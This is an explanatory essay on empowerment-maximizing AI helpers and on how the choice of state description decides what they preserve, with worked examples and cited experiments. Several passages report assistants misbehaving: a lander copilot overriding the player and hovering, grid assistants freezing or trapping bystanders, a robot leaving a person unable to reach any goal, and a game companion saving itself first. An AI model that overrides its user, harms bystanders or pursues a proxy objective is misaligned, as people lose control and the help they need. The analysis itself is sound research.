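# How the choice of state description decides what an empowerment-maximizing assistant preserves

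## What a helper that maximizes empowerment counts

Empowerment measures how much an agent, such as an animal, a robot or a person, can influence what happens next. It comes from information theory and is measured in bits. In a world without chance, an agent's empowerment depends only on how many different situations it can bring about, and rises with that number. Researchers proposed the measure in 2005 as a drive for lone agents that have no task, and others later applied it to people. An AI system that assists someone (a helper, for short) can try to increase that person's empowerment instead of working out what the person wants.

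Counting situations requires a rule for telling them apart. Two evenings at home that differ only in the position of a light switch may count as one situation or as two. The state description, which is a set of variables or a learned code, provides this rule. An outcome is a future situation as the state description records it, so two situations with the same record are one outcome. The description therefore determines how many outcomes a person has, and can also determine which of several possible favors the helper does.

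### Why expand options instead of inferring goals

The older way to build a helper is to have it watch what a person does, infer a reward function (a numerical score for how much the person wants each situation), and act to raise that score. The inference is hard because, as Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, people may act poorly by the standard of their own stated goals, may not know their goals, and may change their minds. A small error in the inferred reward can cause outright harm, because the helper then works hard at the wrong thing. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) question two more basic assumptions of methods that learn a person's utility function: that a true one exists and that behavior is enough to identify it.

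A helper that expands a person's options doesn't need to infer the person's goal. Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle in the house. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) uses this example to explain the general preference for being prepared, which empowerment is meant to capture. A helper can act on the same preference for someone else's benefit. For example, it can clear a blocked hallway without knowing which room the person is heading for. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) tested this approach with human users.

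A more recent paper, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), describes a coding assistant, a language model trained to continue a programmer's text only as long as the continuation is predictable. Each training example uses the longest continuation whose overall likelihood, as estimated by a language model, stays above a threshold. Predictable text is mostly boilerplate, where the programmer has little to decide. The assistant writes that part and stops roughly where a real design decision begins, without having to infer what the program is for.

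Heitzig and Potham also want to avoid guessing at goals, but they object to empowerment in its standard form. They argue that a number of bits cannot be clearly interpreted as an ability to attain goals, which is a large part of what people mean by power. The strength of this objection depends on what the bits measure.

### The definition

The state, s, is the person's starting situation. The horizon is the number of steps the calculation covers. An action, a, is something the person can do or, when the horizon is longer than one step, a sequence of such things chosen in advance. S′ is the outcome at the end of the horizon.

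Mutual information is the amount that one thing reveals about another. Here the two things are the person's action, A, and the outcome, S′:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

H is entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy, and eight equally likely possibilities have 3. The first term measures how varied the outcomes are. The second measures how much of that variety remains once the action is known, which is the part due to chance. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the variety that the person's choice accounts for.

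An engineer would treat the world between action and outcome as a noisy telephone line, with actions going in at one end and outcomes coming out at the other. The channel capacity is the most information that such a line can carry when the sender mixes the possible inputs in the best proportions. Empowerment is the capacity of the line from actions to outcomes:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

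In the formula, p(a) is a mixture of actions, such as taking each of four actions a quarter of the time. The mixture is used only to calculate E(s). Because the formula takes the maximum over all mixtures, E(s) describes what the person could do from s, regardless of what they go on to do.

A lamp with one switch illustrates the two terms. If the switch always works, the person has 1 bit of empowerment. If the lamp does the opposite of the switch setting one time in ten, the person still maximizes empowerment by choosing "on" and "off" equally often. The outcome still has 1 bit of entropy, but chance accounts for 0.47 bits of it, so empowerment falls to 0.53 bits. If the lamp flickers at random whatever the person does, the outcome still has 1 bit of entropy, but all of it comes from chance, so empowerment is zero.

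Without chance the second term vanishes, since the action fixes the outcome. The first term is largest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely, and the formula then reduces, as Salge and colleagues show, to a logarithm:

E(s) = log2 (number of reachable outcomes)

Two actions that lead to the same outcome count once, and doubling the number of reachable outcomes adds one bit. Salge and colleagues illustrate this with a maze of 10 by 10 cells, in which an agent moves one cell at a time or stays put. With a horizon of five steps, empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits in the worst cell, where the agent can reach 11 cells, to 5.52 bits in the best, where it can reach 46. Within a hundred steps, the agent can get from any cell to any other, so every cell scores log2 100, about 6.6 bits, and the measure gives no reason to prefer one to another.

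Many recent helpers use a variant called effective empowerment, which is the same information measured under the person's actual behavior instead of the best possible behavior. Myers and colleagues chose it partly because a helper can observe how the person behaves but has no samples of how an ideally resourceful person would behave. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, call the maximum "potential empowerment" to distinguish it from effective empowerment, while *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) uses "empowerment" alone to mean the effective kind.

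### Where the state description enters

The formula doesn't specify what S′ contains. S′ holds only the features of the future situation that the chosen description records. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) make this choice explicit in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*. They multiply the full future state X by a matrix C, which they call a sensor, to get a sensed output Y = CX. Empowerment is then the capacity of the channel from the actions to Y. If C is the identity matrix, the whole state counts. If C keeps only the rows for position, the person's control over everything else adds nothing to the score.

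Shah and colleagues report that the choice of sensor affects behavior. Their simulated flock splits into two bands heading in opposite directions. In an earlier model, whose agents maximize the number of distinct views they can reach, the flock stays together and shares a heading. The two models differ in more than their sensors, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A description also has a resolution. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) makes both choices explicit in its definition. The outcome is the agent's sensor reading by default, or the full state of the environment where that is available, and an optional parameter ε sets how small a difference still counts. Such a parameter can have a large effect. For example, a heating dial that a person can set anywhere from 15 to 25 degrees offers 11 outcomes (about 3.5 bits) if the description rounds to whole degrees, and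 1,001 (about 10 bits) if it rounds to hundredths.

The same formula for empowerment applies to any set of variables, and renaming the outcomes, or storing them in another format that keeps every difference, leaves the number of bits unchanged. In this sense, Trendafilov and Polani (2019) are right to describe empowerment as "task- and representation-independent" in *Information-theoretic Sensorimotor Foundations of Fitts’ Law*. But a description that merges different outcomes can lower the score but never raise it. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) proves the corresponding result for senses, which limit how much control an agent can observe.

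A lower score would do little harm if it fell evenly on everything the helper might do. It does not fall evenly.

### The door, the lamps and the phone

Suppose a person at home can reach 4 rooms, which is 2 bits of empowerment. A locked door closes off 4 more places. The panel that controls 8 lamps is broken, so the person can't switch them, and the phone is dead. The helper has time to fix one of these three problems.

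Unlocking the door raises the number of places the person can reach from 4 to 8, a gain of 1 bit. Fixing the panel lets the person switch each of the 8 lamps freely, which allows 2^8 = 256 patterns, a gain of 8 bits if lamp patterns count. Fixing the phone allows 16 outcomes (no call, or a call to one of 15 contacts), a gain of 4 bits if calls count.

If outcomes don't depend on chance, the controls are independent (a person who sets the lamps can still walk about and make a call), and the horizon is long enough to use them all, then the numbers of outcomes multiply and the bits add. For instance, a person with a working panel can reach 4 × 256 = 1,024 combinations of place and lamp settings, or 10 bits, compared with 2 bits before the repair.

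| State description | Unlock the door | Fix the lamp panel | Fix the phone | Best repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place only | +1 bit | 0 | 0 | Door |
| Camera image (place and lamps, no calls) | +1 bit | +8 bits | 0 | Lamp panel |
| Place and calls | +1 bit | 0 | +4 bits | Phone |

The best repair is different in every row, even though the house, the person and the possible repairs stay the same. The camera image gives the most troubling result. Repairing the panel scores 7 bits more than repairing the door, though few people have any use for 256 patterns of lamps. Most people would want to be able to call a doctor or a daughter, but repairing the phone scores nothing because the image does not record who, if anyone, is on the line.

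Adding the missing variable is not enough to make the helper fix the phone. Under a description that records places, lamps and calls together, the door gains 1 bit, the phone 4 and the panel 8, so the helper still fixes the panel. It chooses the phone only if the description also omits the lamps or records them in less detail. If the description records how many lamps are lit but not which ones, the panel has nine possible outcomes and gains about 3.2 bits, less than the phone's 4. If it records only whether the house is lit or dark, the panel gains 1 bit, the same as the door. A very detailed description is therefore not a safe default.

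Changing the measure does not remove the difficulty either. Under effective empowerment, a panel that the person would never touch adds nothing, which is welcome. But suppose the person makes a call on one evening in ten, and rings one of two friends with equal chance. The phone now adds about 0.57 bits per evening instead of 4, and the 13 contacts the person never rings, including the doctor, add nothing. A person who idly plays with the switches, however, can push the panel's score back up toward 8 bits.

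*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that a robot that maximizes empowerment can leave a person unable to attain any goal. In its toy example, the robot can either free a board of two-way toggles, which serve no goal and block the way to everything the person might want, or freeze the toggles and open the way to every goal. There are 7 toggles, 4 possible goals and 3 steps. If the toggles are free, the person has 8 choices at each step (flip one toggle or none), which makes 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. If they are frozen, the person can reach any one of the 4 goals at any of the 3 steps, or none at all, which makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. The robot therefore frees the toggles, and the person can't attain a single goal.

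Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole histories, whereas the house example uses end states. The ranking is the same either way. Three steps are enough to produce 64 toggle patterns (6 bits), compared with 5 end states (about 2.3 bits) for the real help. When whole histories are counted, the board ranks higher whenever there are more toggles than goals, and its lead grows without limit as toggles and steps increase. They think the real world is similar, because human goals are few and coarse compared with the number of ways the world can be; people care whether a room is clean, for example, but not where each speck of dust lies.

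The result depends on including the toggles in the state description. Without them, the board scores zero and the real help still scores 3.70 bits, so the robot does the right thing. But the robot can't learn from the formula that the toggles should be left out, because the formula counts a useless toggle the same way it counts the switch on a wheelchair.

Researchers have decided which differences count in several ways. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) count a difference if the agent can perceive it with its own senses. Ji and colleagues, who study lone agents rather than helpers, choose the variables by hand so that their agents can't score highly through "controllable but meaningless variables". In a survival game, they count only what the agent carries and leave out health, hunger and thirst, because full control over health would include being able to make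 it worse. A third approach is to learn the description through training. According to *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026), representations learned through empowerment capture the aspects of the world that matter for control and nothing else. Those aspects would presumably include a working lamp panel, since a person controls it. Heitzig and Potham start from a list of possible goals. On their measure, a person who can be sure of attaining any one of k goals has log2 k bits of power, so lamp patterns count separately only if the list separates them.

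Each of these proposals includes some differences and leaves out others, and the person lives with the repair that results. Who or what should choose the description, and is that choice already a value judgment?

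## Outcomes fixed in advance by the person's senses or the designer

The earliest work on empowerment avoided the question of who should choose the state description by defining an outcome as whatever the agent's own sensors register. An agent's eyes, ears or fingertips already distinguish some situations and not others, so a designer doesn't have to supply a description.

### What a body counts

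In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv built the measure on this idea. They wanted it to guide any creature in any surroundings without a designer tuning it for each task. They drew on the psychologist James Gibson, who argued that animals see a place in terms of what they can perceive and do there, rather than as geometry. Their definition therefore measures how much an agent's actuators (such as muscles or motors) can affect what its sensors detect. By this definition, an agent with a hundred actions that all have the same effect on its sensors has no control, whatever those actions change elsewhere.

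Defining outcomes by what the person can perceive has advantages for a helper. Control that a person can't perceive is hard to use, because the person never learns whether an action worked. The description also adapts to each person. In the house with the broken lamp panel and the dead phone, a blind person can't see any of the 256 lamp patterns, so fixing the panel would add almost nothing to their empowerment, and the helper fixes the phone.

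Klyubin and colleagues used a simulation to test how an agent's senses affect its empowerment. The agent lives on an endless square grid, where it can step in four directions or stay put, and a box occupies one cell. The agent always senses its own position. The researchers varied whether it also senses the box and whether it can push it, and calculated empowerment over five steps from every nearby cell.

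| | Box can't move | Agent can push the box |
|---|---|---|
| Agent senses only its own position | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 bits everywhere |
| Agent also senses the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 to 7.79 bits |

On an empty grid, the agent can reach 61 cells in five steps, which is 5.93 bits. An immovable box puts a few cells out of a nearby agent's reach, and sensing the box makes no difference because the agent can't move it. A box that the agent can push matters only if the agent senses it. Two routes to the same cell can then leave the box in different places and count as two outcomes, so the best cell offers about 221 outcomes instead of 61. Salge and colleagues stress that sensing the box gives the agent no more power over the world, and only lets it tell apart situations that already existed.

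A helper would have a reason to bring the box closer if it worked for the sensing agent, but not if it worked for the other agent, even though both agents have the same muscles and surroundings.

### The complaint about homeostasis

Klyubin and colleagues contrast empowerment with homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and acidity steady. They grant that the mechanism is simple and universal, but object that the choice of variables is not, because different branches of the animal kingdom have evolved to regulate different variables.

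The formula for empowerment is the same for a bacterium and a chimpanzee, but its value depends on their sensors, and evolution has given them different ones. In the box simulation, the researchers chose the sensor. They had the agent sense its absolute position "for the sake of simplicity" and added or removed the box by hand. The same grid produced a flat empowerment map in one case and a map with a peak in the other.

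Empowerment still keeps part of its advantage over homeostasis, because it doesn't need a target for every variable, such as a body temperature of 37 degrees. A living animal's sensors are also a fact of anatomy, which a biologist can study without deciding what is good for the animal. The complaint is strongest when someone has to specify the sensors, as in a simulation or a helper's model of a person.

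Salge and colleagues see this choice as a useful way to direct an agent's behavior. To make an agent concentrate on changing its location, they suggest calculating its empowerment with a location sensor only. They also describe a problem with sensing too much. If the agent in their 10-by-10 maze could sense every action it had taken as well as its position, each sequence of actions would count as a separate outcome. With five actions available at each of five steps, there are 3,125 possible sequences. Every cell would therefore score 11.6 bits, including dead ends where most moves hit a wall, and the agent would have no reason to prefer any cell. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after gods so knowing and powerful that they had to act through limited human fighters to find anything worth doing. An agent needs limits on what it senses and does, and in 2013 Salge and colleagues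 considered which limits are right an open research question.

Empowerment can itself be used to choose the sensors. In experiments they describe, a genetic algorithm, a search that mutates and selects candidate designs, placed an agent's sensors to maximize its empowerment. The sensors detected a marker substance whose concentration fell with distance from the center of a grid. The search produced two kinds of sensor that nobody had specified. When the agent started some way from the center, the sensors clustered around the spot where the center lay and so located it in two dimensions. When the agent started farther away, they settled into an arrangement that gave only a heading.

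The algorithm found a good way to sense the marker, but the researchers had chosen that marker and set a small penalty for each sensor. Without some penalty, the search would not favor leaving anything out, because merging outcomes can never raise the score.

### A robot's model of a person's senses

In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) applied the measure, previously used for lone agents, to people. Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws require a robot not to harm humans, to obey them, and to protect itself. Salge and Polani wanted similar behavior without requiring a robot to understand words such as "harm". They replaced the rule against harm with human empowerment, the capacity of the channel from the person's actuators to the person's sensors. The robot chooses its actions to keep that capacity high.

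In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's path, and the robot can stop the beam with its body unharmed. Human empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then walk past. This happens only when the person is close enough to pass the beam within the horizon. A robot standing right beside the person lowers human empowerment because it is in the way.

The robot behaves sensibly although nobody told it about lasers or obstruction, but the simulated person senses only their own position. A real person may want a steadying arm or some company, and a robot that offers either is an obstacle when empowerment is measured by the number of reachable positions. Pain affects this measure only if it stops the person from moving. Death reduces empowerment to zero under any state description, because a dead person's actions all have the same effect. This is a strength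 of the approach, though it covers only the most extreme harm.

Salge and Polani also discuss a computer game in which a companion character protects the player. Each character senses the contents of nearby squares, and the companion looks two steps ahead. When enemies threaten both of them, the companion first saves itself, letting the player take a minor hit, and then kills the enemies. Salge and Polani defend this choice, arguing that a player may well prefer a small wound to losing the companion. The state description gives the wound little weight, because a wound that leaves the player able to act removes none of the nearby squares from the count.

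They write that choosing the sensors amounts to "assigning which distinctions between states of the world should be considered relevant". If a person is modeled with position sensors, the robot protects their mobility. If the model adds vision, the robot also has reason to protect the person's access to different views. They suggest keeping the robot sensors linked to "capabilities worth preserving", since robots often carry more sensors than they need, and add that the choice of sensors for the human matters in the same way. Anatomy alone can't determine that choice, because it can show which capabilities a person has but not which are worth preserving.

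Salge and Polani make a similar judgment in defining transfer empowerment, their substitute for obedience. It is the capacity of the channel from the person's actions to the robot's sensors. A robot that reliably follows a person's movements scores well on it. If the person and the robot both sensed the whole world, transfer empowerment and human empowerment would be equal. Salge and Polani distinguish the two quantities by giving the person and the robot different sensors, partly because they expect a bit of human empowerment to be worth more than a bit of transfer empowerment.

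In their 2026 paper, Shah and colleagues use "sensor" to mean the matrix that selects what an agent seeks to control. In 2005 the word meant a channel through which an agent found out about the world, such as an eye or an ear. Shah and colleagues also define an altruistic agent, which acts to maximize another agent's empowerment, measured through that other agent's sensor. This is the right sensor to use if the aim is to help. A helper can investigate someone's hearing without knowing their aims, but it can't fill in the matrix that way, because the matrix represents those aims.

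Even a model of the human body requires choosing what to include in the state. Trendafilov and Polani modeled a person reaching for a target with one arm, and proposed that people may move in ways that keep empowerment high despite muscle noise. They assumed that the person perceives the arm's true state, which they described by velocity and acceleration. They left out position because empowerment in their model is the same wherever the arm is. Empowerment is then highest when the arm is at rest and muscle noise is lowest. Among four simulated ways of making the same 16-centimeter movement, the best averaged 0.94 bits of empowerment and the worst 0.82. These figures measure how precisely a person can control the arm's motion, but not where the hand ends up, which is the point of reaching. That may suit a theory of movement, but an assistant that used the same description would have no reason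 to move a cup within the person's reach.

### Whether better knowledge of the senses would help

A helper has only a model of the person's senses. Salge and Polani say the robot must work out which thing in the room is the human, what that human can do, and how the human perceives the world. Even a perfect model would leave a problem, because human senses register a great deal that nobody cares about. A sighted person can tell all 256 lamp patterns apart, so a helper with an accurate model of sight and hearing still fixes the panel before the phone.

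The senses can also miss outcomes that people care about, such as the effects of a will or a donation to strangers abroad. Under the 2005 definition, an effect that never returns to the agent's sensors adds nothing to its empowerment, as with the box that the agent pushes without sensing it. The donor may see a receipt, but it looks the same whether or not the money does any good.

In defense of the sensor-based view, Salge and Polani argue that a rough model of human perception and action is enough to start with, and that a robot can then apply it in many situations. A mistake about someone's senses is also easier to find than a mistake about their goals, because a hearing test can show which tones they hear, but no comparable test can show what they want from life.

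They rely on evolution to exclude irrelevant detail. Senses use energy, and a sense that makes no useful difference tends to disappear. Fish that live in permanent darkness, for example, lose the use of their eyes. Evolution has therefore already selected human senses for relevance, and their limited resolution keeps the number of outcomes finite.

This reply is weaker. Evolution can remove an eye, but it can't remove only the lamp patterns from what the eye sees, because the sight that helps people find food and recognize faces also registers everything else in view. Evolution also selected for survival and reproduction in past surroundings, which is only loosely related to what a person at home wants help with today.

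For a lone robot or a simulated animal, the sensor-based view gives a definite answer without any judgment about values. But a helper that applies it literally must include the lamp panel along with everything else the person can see. Salge and Polani avoid this by selecting among the senses, but someone must choose which ones.

### A designer's choice: doors and blocks

Designers of assistants have usually picked position as the outcome. It is easy to measure, and many tasks robots could assist with involve getting somewhere. Researchers who train agents to discover skills without a set task also often pick coordinates by hand.

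Du and colleagues illustrate the choice in their 2020 paper with a robot that operates four doors, A to D. A person wants to go through C. A robot that infers the person's goal guesses wrong and opens B. A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves the other two shut because neither would add to the person's empowerment: the person can't fit through A, and anyone who goes through D ends up where C would have taken them.

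The verdict on A follows from what the person's body can do, while the verdict on D follows from how the state is described. Du and colleagues count locations, so C and D are one option. If the route counted as part of the outcome, opening D would add an option, and someone who wanted to avoid a colleague in doorway C would want it.

Their first experiment uses a small grid in which heavy blocks trap a simulated person, who heads straight for a goal cell when the way is clear. The helper can move blocks to adjacent free cells but doesn't know the goal. To estimate the person's empowerment, it samples 1,000 possible trajectories, counts the distinct end states, and takes the logarithm of that count. An end state consists of the positions of the person and the blocks. If only the person moves in these samples, including the blocks doesn't change the count, because the person can't shift them.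 The count is then the number of cells the person can reach, as with the immovable box of 2005.

Du and colleagues ran 100 trials for each setting and counted a trial as a failure if the person hadn't reached the goal within 1,000 steps. They compared the empowerment helper with helpers that infer the goal from the person's movements and with one that was given the goal. The average step counts exclude failed trials.

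| Helper | Person trapped in a corner: success (steps) | Person trapped in the center: success (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal from all cells | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximizes the count of end states | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
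| Maximizes the variance of end states | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

Goal inference works best when the list of candidate goals is short and correct. When it fails, the helper has typically put a block on the true goal. The person then waits beside the block, which gives the helper no new evidence, so both stay stuck. The empowerment helper avoids this because every cell the person can stand on counts toward its objective, but the person takes longer to reach the goal.

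The experiment supports empowerment as a way to help without a list of goals, but it provides little evidence about how to choose a state description. Du and colleagues replaced a list of likely goals with a decision about what kind of thing a goal is. That decision couldn't be wrong in the world they built, because every goal there is a cell for the person to stand on, and the description counts exactly those cells.

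### The lunar lander

Their second experiment tested people playing the computer game Lunar Lander, in which a player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Most people find it very hard. Du and colleagues trained an AI copilot that receives the player's input and can override it, but doesn't receive the location of the flags. The copilot earns a reward for landing successfully between them and, in the empowerment version, a small bonus at each moment of the flight.

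Counting distinct outcomes makes little sense when positions are continuous, and estimating the channel capacity was too slow for training alongside a person. Du and colleagues therefore simulated 10 random trajectories from each state and used the variance of the final positions as a proxy for empowerment. The copilot's input includes the craft's velocity, tilt, spin and contact with the ground, but the bonus uses only the final positions.

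The first tests paired the copilots with imperfect simulated pilots. With a pilot that took a wrong action 30% of the time, the pair landed successfully in 30.7% of attempts with the bonus and 8.5% without it. Success rates were also higher with the bonus when the pilot only steered left or right (10.8% versus 2.8%) or did nothing (9.7% versus 5.9%). When the pilot tended to repeat its last action, the rates were about the same with the bonus (37.3%) and without it (38.4%).

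Twenty people aged 21 to 49 then took part in a user study. After 25 practice rounds, each played 50 rounds with each copilot, in an order that Du and colleagues balanced across participants. The teams landed successfully in 17% of rounds without the bonus and 33% with it, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. Participants also agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale). They rated their own control over the craft higher with that copilot, 4.7 against 3.6, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions. Participants' comments suggested that the copilot with the bonus steadied the craft but reduced their control over the side thrusters somewhat.

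The bonus helped only at a low weight. Du and colleagues multiplied it by 0.001 before adding it to the landing reward. When they set the weight too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, and the craft never landed.

The bonus favors hovering because a craft in the air can still drift to many positions, while one that has landed can reach few. This ranking is the same at every weight, but the weight determines whether the craft hovers or lands. At 0.001, the landing reward outweighs the bonus.

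The choice of position is also only part of the cause. If the bonus also counted speed and tilt, a flying craft could still reach more outcomes than a parked one. Even a description that recorded only the final landing site would favor staying aloft, because landing at one site rules out the others. Any helper that values open options has a reason to resist a commitment, whichever variables it counts. The choice of position does explain why a gentle landing and a crash at the same spot receive the same bonus.

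The bonus also measures the craft's options rather than the player's. The player and the copilot steer the same craft, and the simulated trajectories fire its thrusters at random, so the variance is the same whether the player's commands get through or the copilot ignores them all. A copilot that takes over and hovers can therefore receive the full bonus for "human" empowerment while the player has no influence.

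Du and colleagues compared copilots with and without the bonus and tried different weights, but they always based the bonus on position. The rise from 17% to 33% is good evidence that this bonus helps people land, but it doesn't show that position was a good choice of variable. A bonus based on tilt or speed might have done better or worse.

### Why a variance depends on units

Recording the same outcomes in different units changes their variance but not the channel capacity. If a designer switches from meters to centimeters, every position value becomes 100 times larger and every variance 10,000 times larger. In the lander, where a weight of 0.001 worked best, a change of that size would have the same effect as raising the weight to 10, the top of the range Du and colleagues searched.

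A designer can correct for this by adjusting the weight if there is only one coordinate, but with two, the units can also reverse a ranking. Suppose that craft A can reach two spots 4 meters apart at the same height, and craft B can reach two spots 2 meters apart, one directly above the other. A's variance is four times B's. If the designer now records height in centimeters and leaves sideways position in meters, B's variance becomes 2,500 times A's. No weight on the total can undo this reversal. Each craft has two reachable outcomes, so each has 1 bit of empowerment in any units, provided neither is subject to chance.

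In a continuous world, capacity keeps this advantage only if the designer is careful. Shah and colleagues add observation noise to their sensors so that capacity stays finite. For one coordinate, their formula reduces to

E = ½ log2 (1 + V / N)

where V is the largest variance that the agent's actions can produce in the sensed position, and N is the variance of the noise. With V at 1 square meter and N at 0.01, empowerment is about 3.3 bits. In centimeters, V is 10,000 and N is 100, so the ratio and the result stay the same. But if a programmer converts the positions and leaves N at 0.01, the score jumps to about 10 bits. The noise sets how small a difference still counts, so it belongs to the state description and has to change units along with everything else.

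Variance also measures the spread of the options rather than their number. Eleven spots in a row, 1 meter apart, have a variance of 10 square meters if the person is equally likely to end up at each. The two end spots alone have a variance of 25. A helper that maximizes variance would therefore prefer to leave a person those two spots instead of all eleven, although the count falls from 3.5 bits to 1. Blocking only the middle spot would also raise the variance, from 10 to 11. This may partly explain why the variance helper on the grid was slower than the counting helper and sometimes blocked the goal.

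Variance can also come from chance. If gusts of wind scatter a craft whatever anyone does, its variance is high but its empowerment is zero, as with the lamp that flickers at random. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their stand-in assumes the same low level of noise everywhere. They checked it on a simulated pendulum, where it peaked in the upright position, as true empowerment does. The stand-in made their user study possible, but the study's results are about variance, and they apply to empowerment only where variance rises and falls with control.

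### Whose position counts

A person's options often depend on other people, whom a state description can include or leave out. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, which Claire Yang and colleagues published in 2025 and revised in 2026, introduces a set of simulated worlds called Disempower-Grid to study this. Each world is a 5-by-5 grid with walls and boxes, where an assistant helps a user while a bystander pursues their own goals. The assistant counts as disempowering the bystander if the bystander's empowerment is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random.

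Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. In each layout, they trained one assistant to maximize the user's empowerment and another to infer and serve the user's goal. The table shows the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
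| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants harmed the bystander by staying on the bystander's goal, and some left a bystander shut in a corner because freeing them did not help the user. Goal-inferring assistants often froze the bystander when the user was nearby.

The paper's formal definition measures the information that an agent's actions carry into the joint state, which includes the positions of everyone and every box. The procedure in its appendix instead fixes an agent's first action, lets everyone move at random for the rest of three steps, and records only that agent's own final position. It then calculates how much the first action reveals about that position, with all first actions equally likely. Boxes and other people affect the score only by getting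 in the agent's way, so control over another person's position doesn't count as power for the user.

This restriction changes the assistant's incentives toward the bystander. Under the joint state, the bystander could play the same role for the user as the pushable box did for the agent of 2005. Suppose the user can either step into a corridor and back or stay put. The user ends up in the same cell either way, but in the first case the bystander has had to turn around. If the bystander's position counts, those are two different outcomes, so an assistant that maximizes the user's empowerment has a reason to make the bystander easier for the user to move. It also has a reason not to freeze the bystander, since the user can't steer someone who doesn't move. When only the user's own position counts, both incentives disappear, and the bystander matters only as a possible obstacle.

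Yang and colleagues suggest instead that the figure is as low as 27% because the assistant expects the bystander to move at random and so has little reason to stop those movements. That may be right, but they tested only one state description, so their results can't separate this explanation from the effect of leaving the bystander's position out of the description.

The procedure also differs from true empowerment because it treats all actions as equally likely. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) explains that this makes the score misleading when many actions lead to the same outcome. Suppose a user in a dead end has five possible moves, of which one leads out and four leave the user in place. The user can choose between two outcomes, so one-step empowerment is 1 bit, but the procedure gives a score of only 0.72 bits. With 99 useless moves and one useful one, the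 score would be 0.08 bits, though the user could still choose between the same two outcomes.

Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximizes the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 110 more layouts. In 106 of these, an assistant serving only the user disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. It also reduced how often the user reached their goals. Yang and colleagues chose to weight the two people equally, and they note that no fact determines whom an assistant should put first.

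The losses measured in the paper are losses of mobility, meaning that a bystander's first move makes less difference to where that bystander stands three steps later. One of the paper's motivating examples involves a different kind of loss. A manager's scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, so the rest of the team can no longer arrange their own work, although they can move around as freely as before. To measure this loss, a designer would have to decide which features of a shared calendar count, and none is as obvious a choice as position is on a grid. A camera image with a million pixels presents the same problem. Some researchers have therefore used a trained network to make this choice, for example one that learns contrastive successor representations, which place a situation close to those likely to follow it.

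## Outcomes learned from data as embeddings

With a trained network, a designer doesn't have to choose which features of a calendar, a camera image or a page of text should count. The network converts the whole record into an embedding, a list of numbers that places some situations close together and others far apart. Training adjusts the numbers until they help predict what happens next, and details that don't help tend to drop out.

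This approach is most attractive where hand-picked variables work worst. Position was an obvious choice on a grid, but no short list of coordinates describes a kitchen, a website or a computer program. A designer may also forget a variable, such as phone calls. More experience won't add calls to a hand-written description, but a network that receives a record of them can learn that dialing changes what happens next. The method needs no model of the person's goals or senses, and much the same procedure works on images and text.

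### Three networks and a subtraction

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers and colleagues applied this idea to assistance with a method they called Empowerment via Successor Representations.

Let s be the current situation, a the person's action, b the helper's action, and g a situation some random number of steps later. The method trains three networks, each of which produces a list of numbers:

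- φ(s, b, a) embeds the current situation together with both actions.
- φ′(s, b) embeds the current situation and the helper's action, but not the person's.
- ψ(g) embeds the later situation.

The score of a pair is the dot product of its two lists: multiply them number by number and add up the results. Training is contrastive, which means that the networks learn to tell true pairs from random ones. Each batch contains N moments from the recorded interaction, x₁ to x_N, and the later situations that followed them, y₁ to y_N. Training raises this quantity:

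Σᵢ [ log( e^(xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xᵢ·yⱼ) ) + log( e^(xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ·yᵢ) ) ]

The first fraction is large when a moment scores higher with its own future than with the other futures in the batch. The second is large when a future scores higher with the moment it followed than with the other moments. The same training runs once with φ and once with φ′, and both runs share ψ.

If training succeeds completely, the scores become logarithms of probability ratios:

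φ(s, b, a) · ψ(g) = log [ P(g | s, b, a) / P(g) ] + c₁

φ′(s, b) · ψ(g) = log [ P(g | s, b) / P(g) ] + c₂

P(g) is how common the later situation is in the data overall. It appears in both lines, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The difference is the helper's reward:

(φ(s, b, a) − φ′(s, b)) · ψ(g) = log [ P(g | s, b, a) / P(g | s, b) ] + c₁ − c₂

The constants are the same everywhere, so they don't affect which behavior earns the most.

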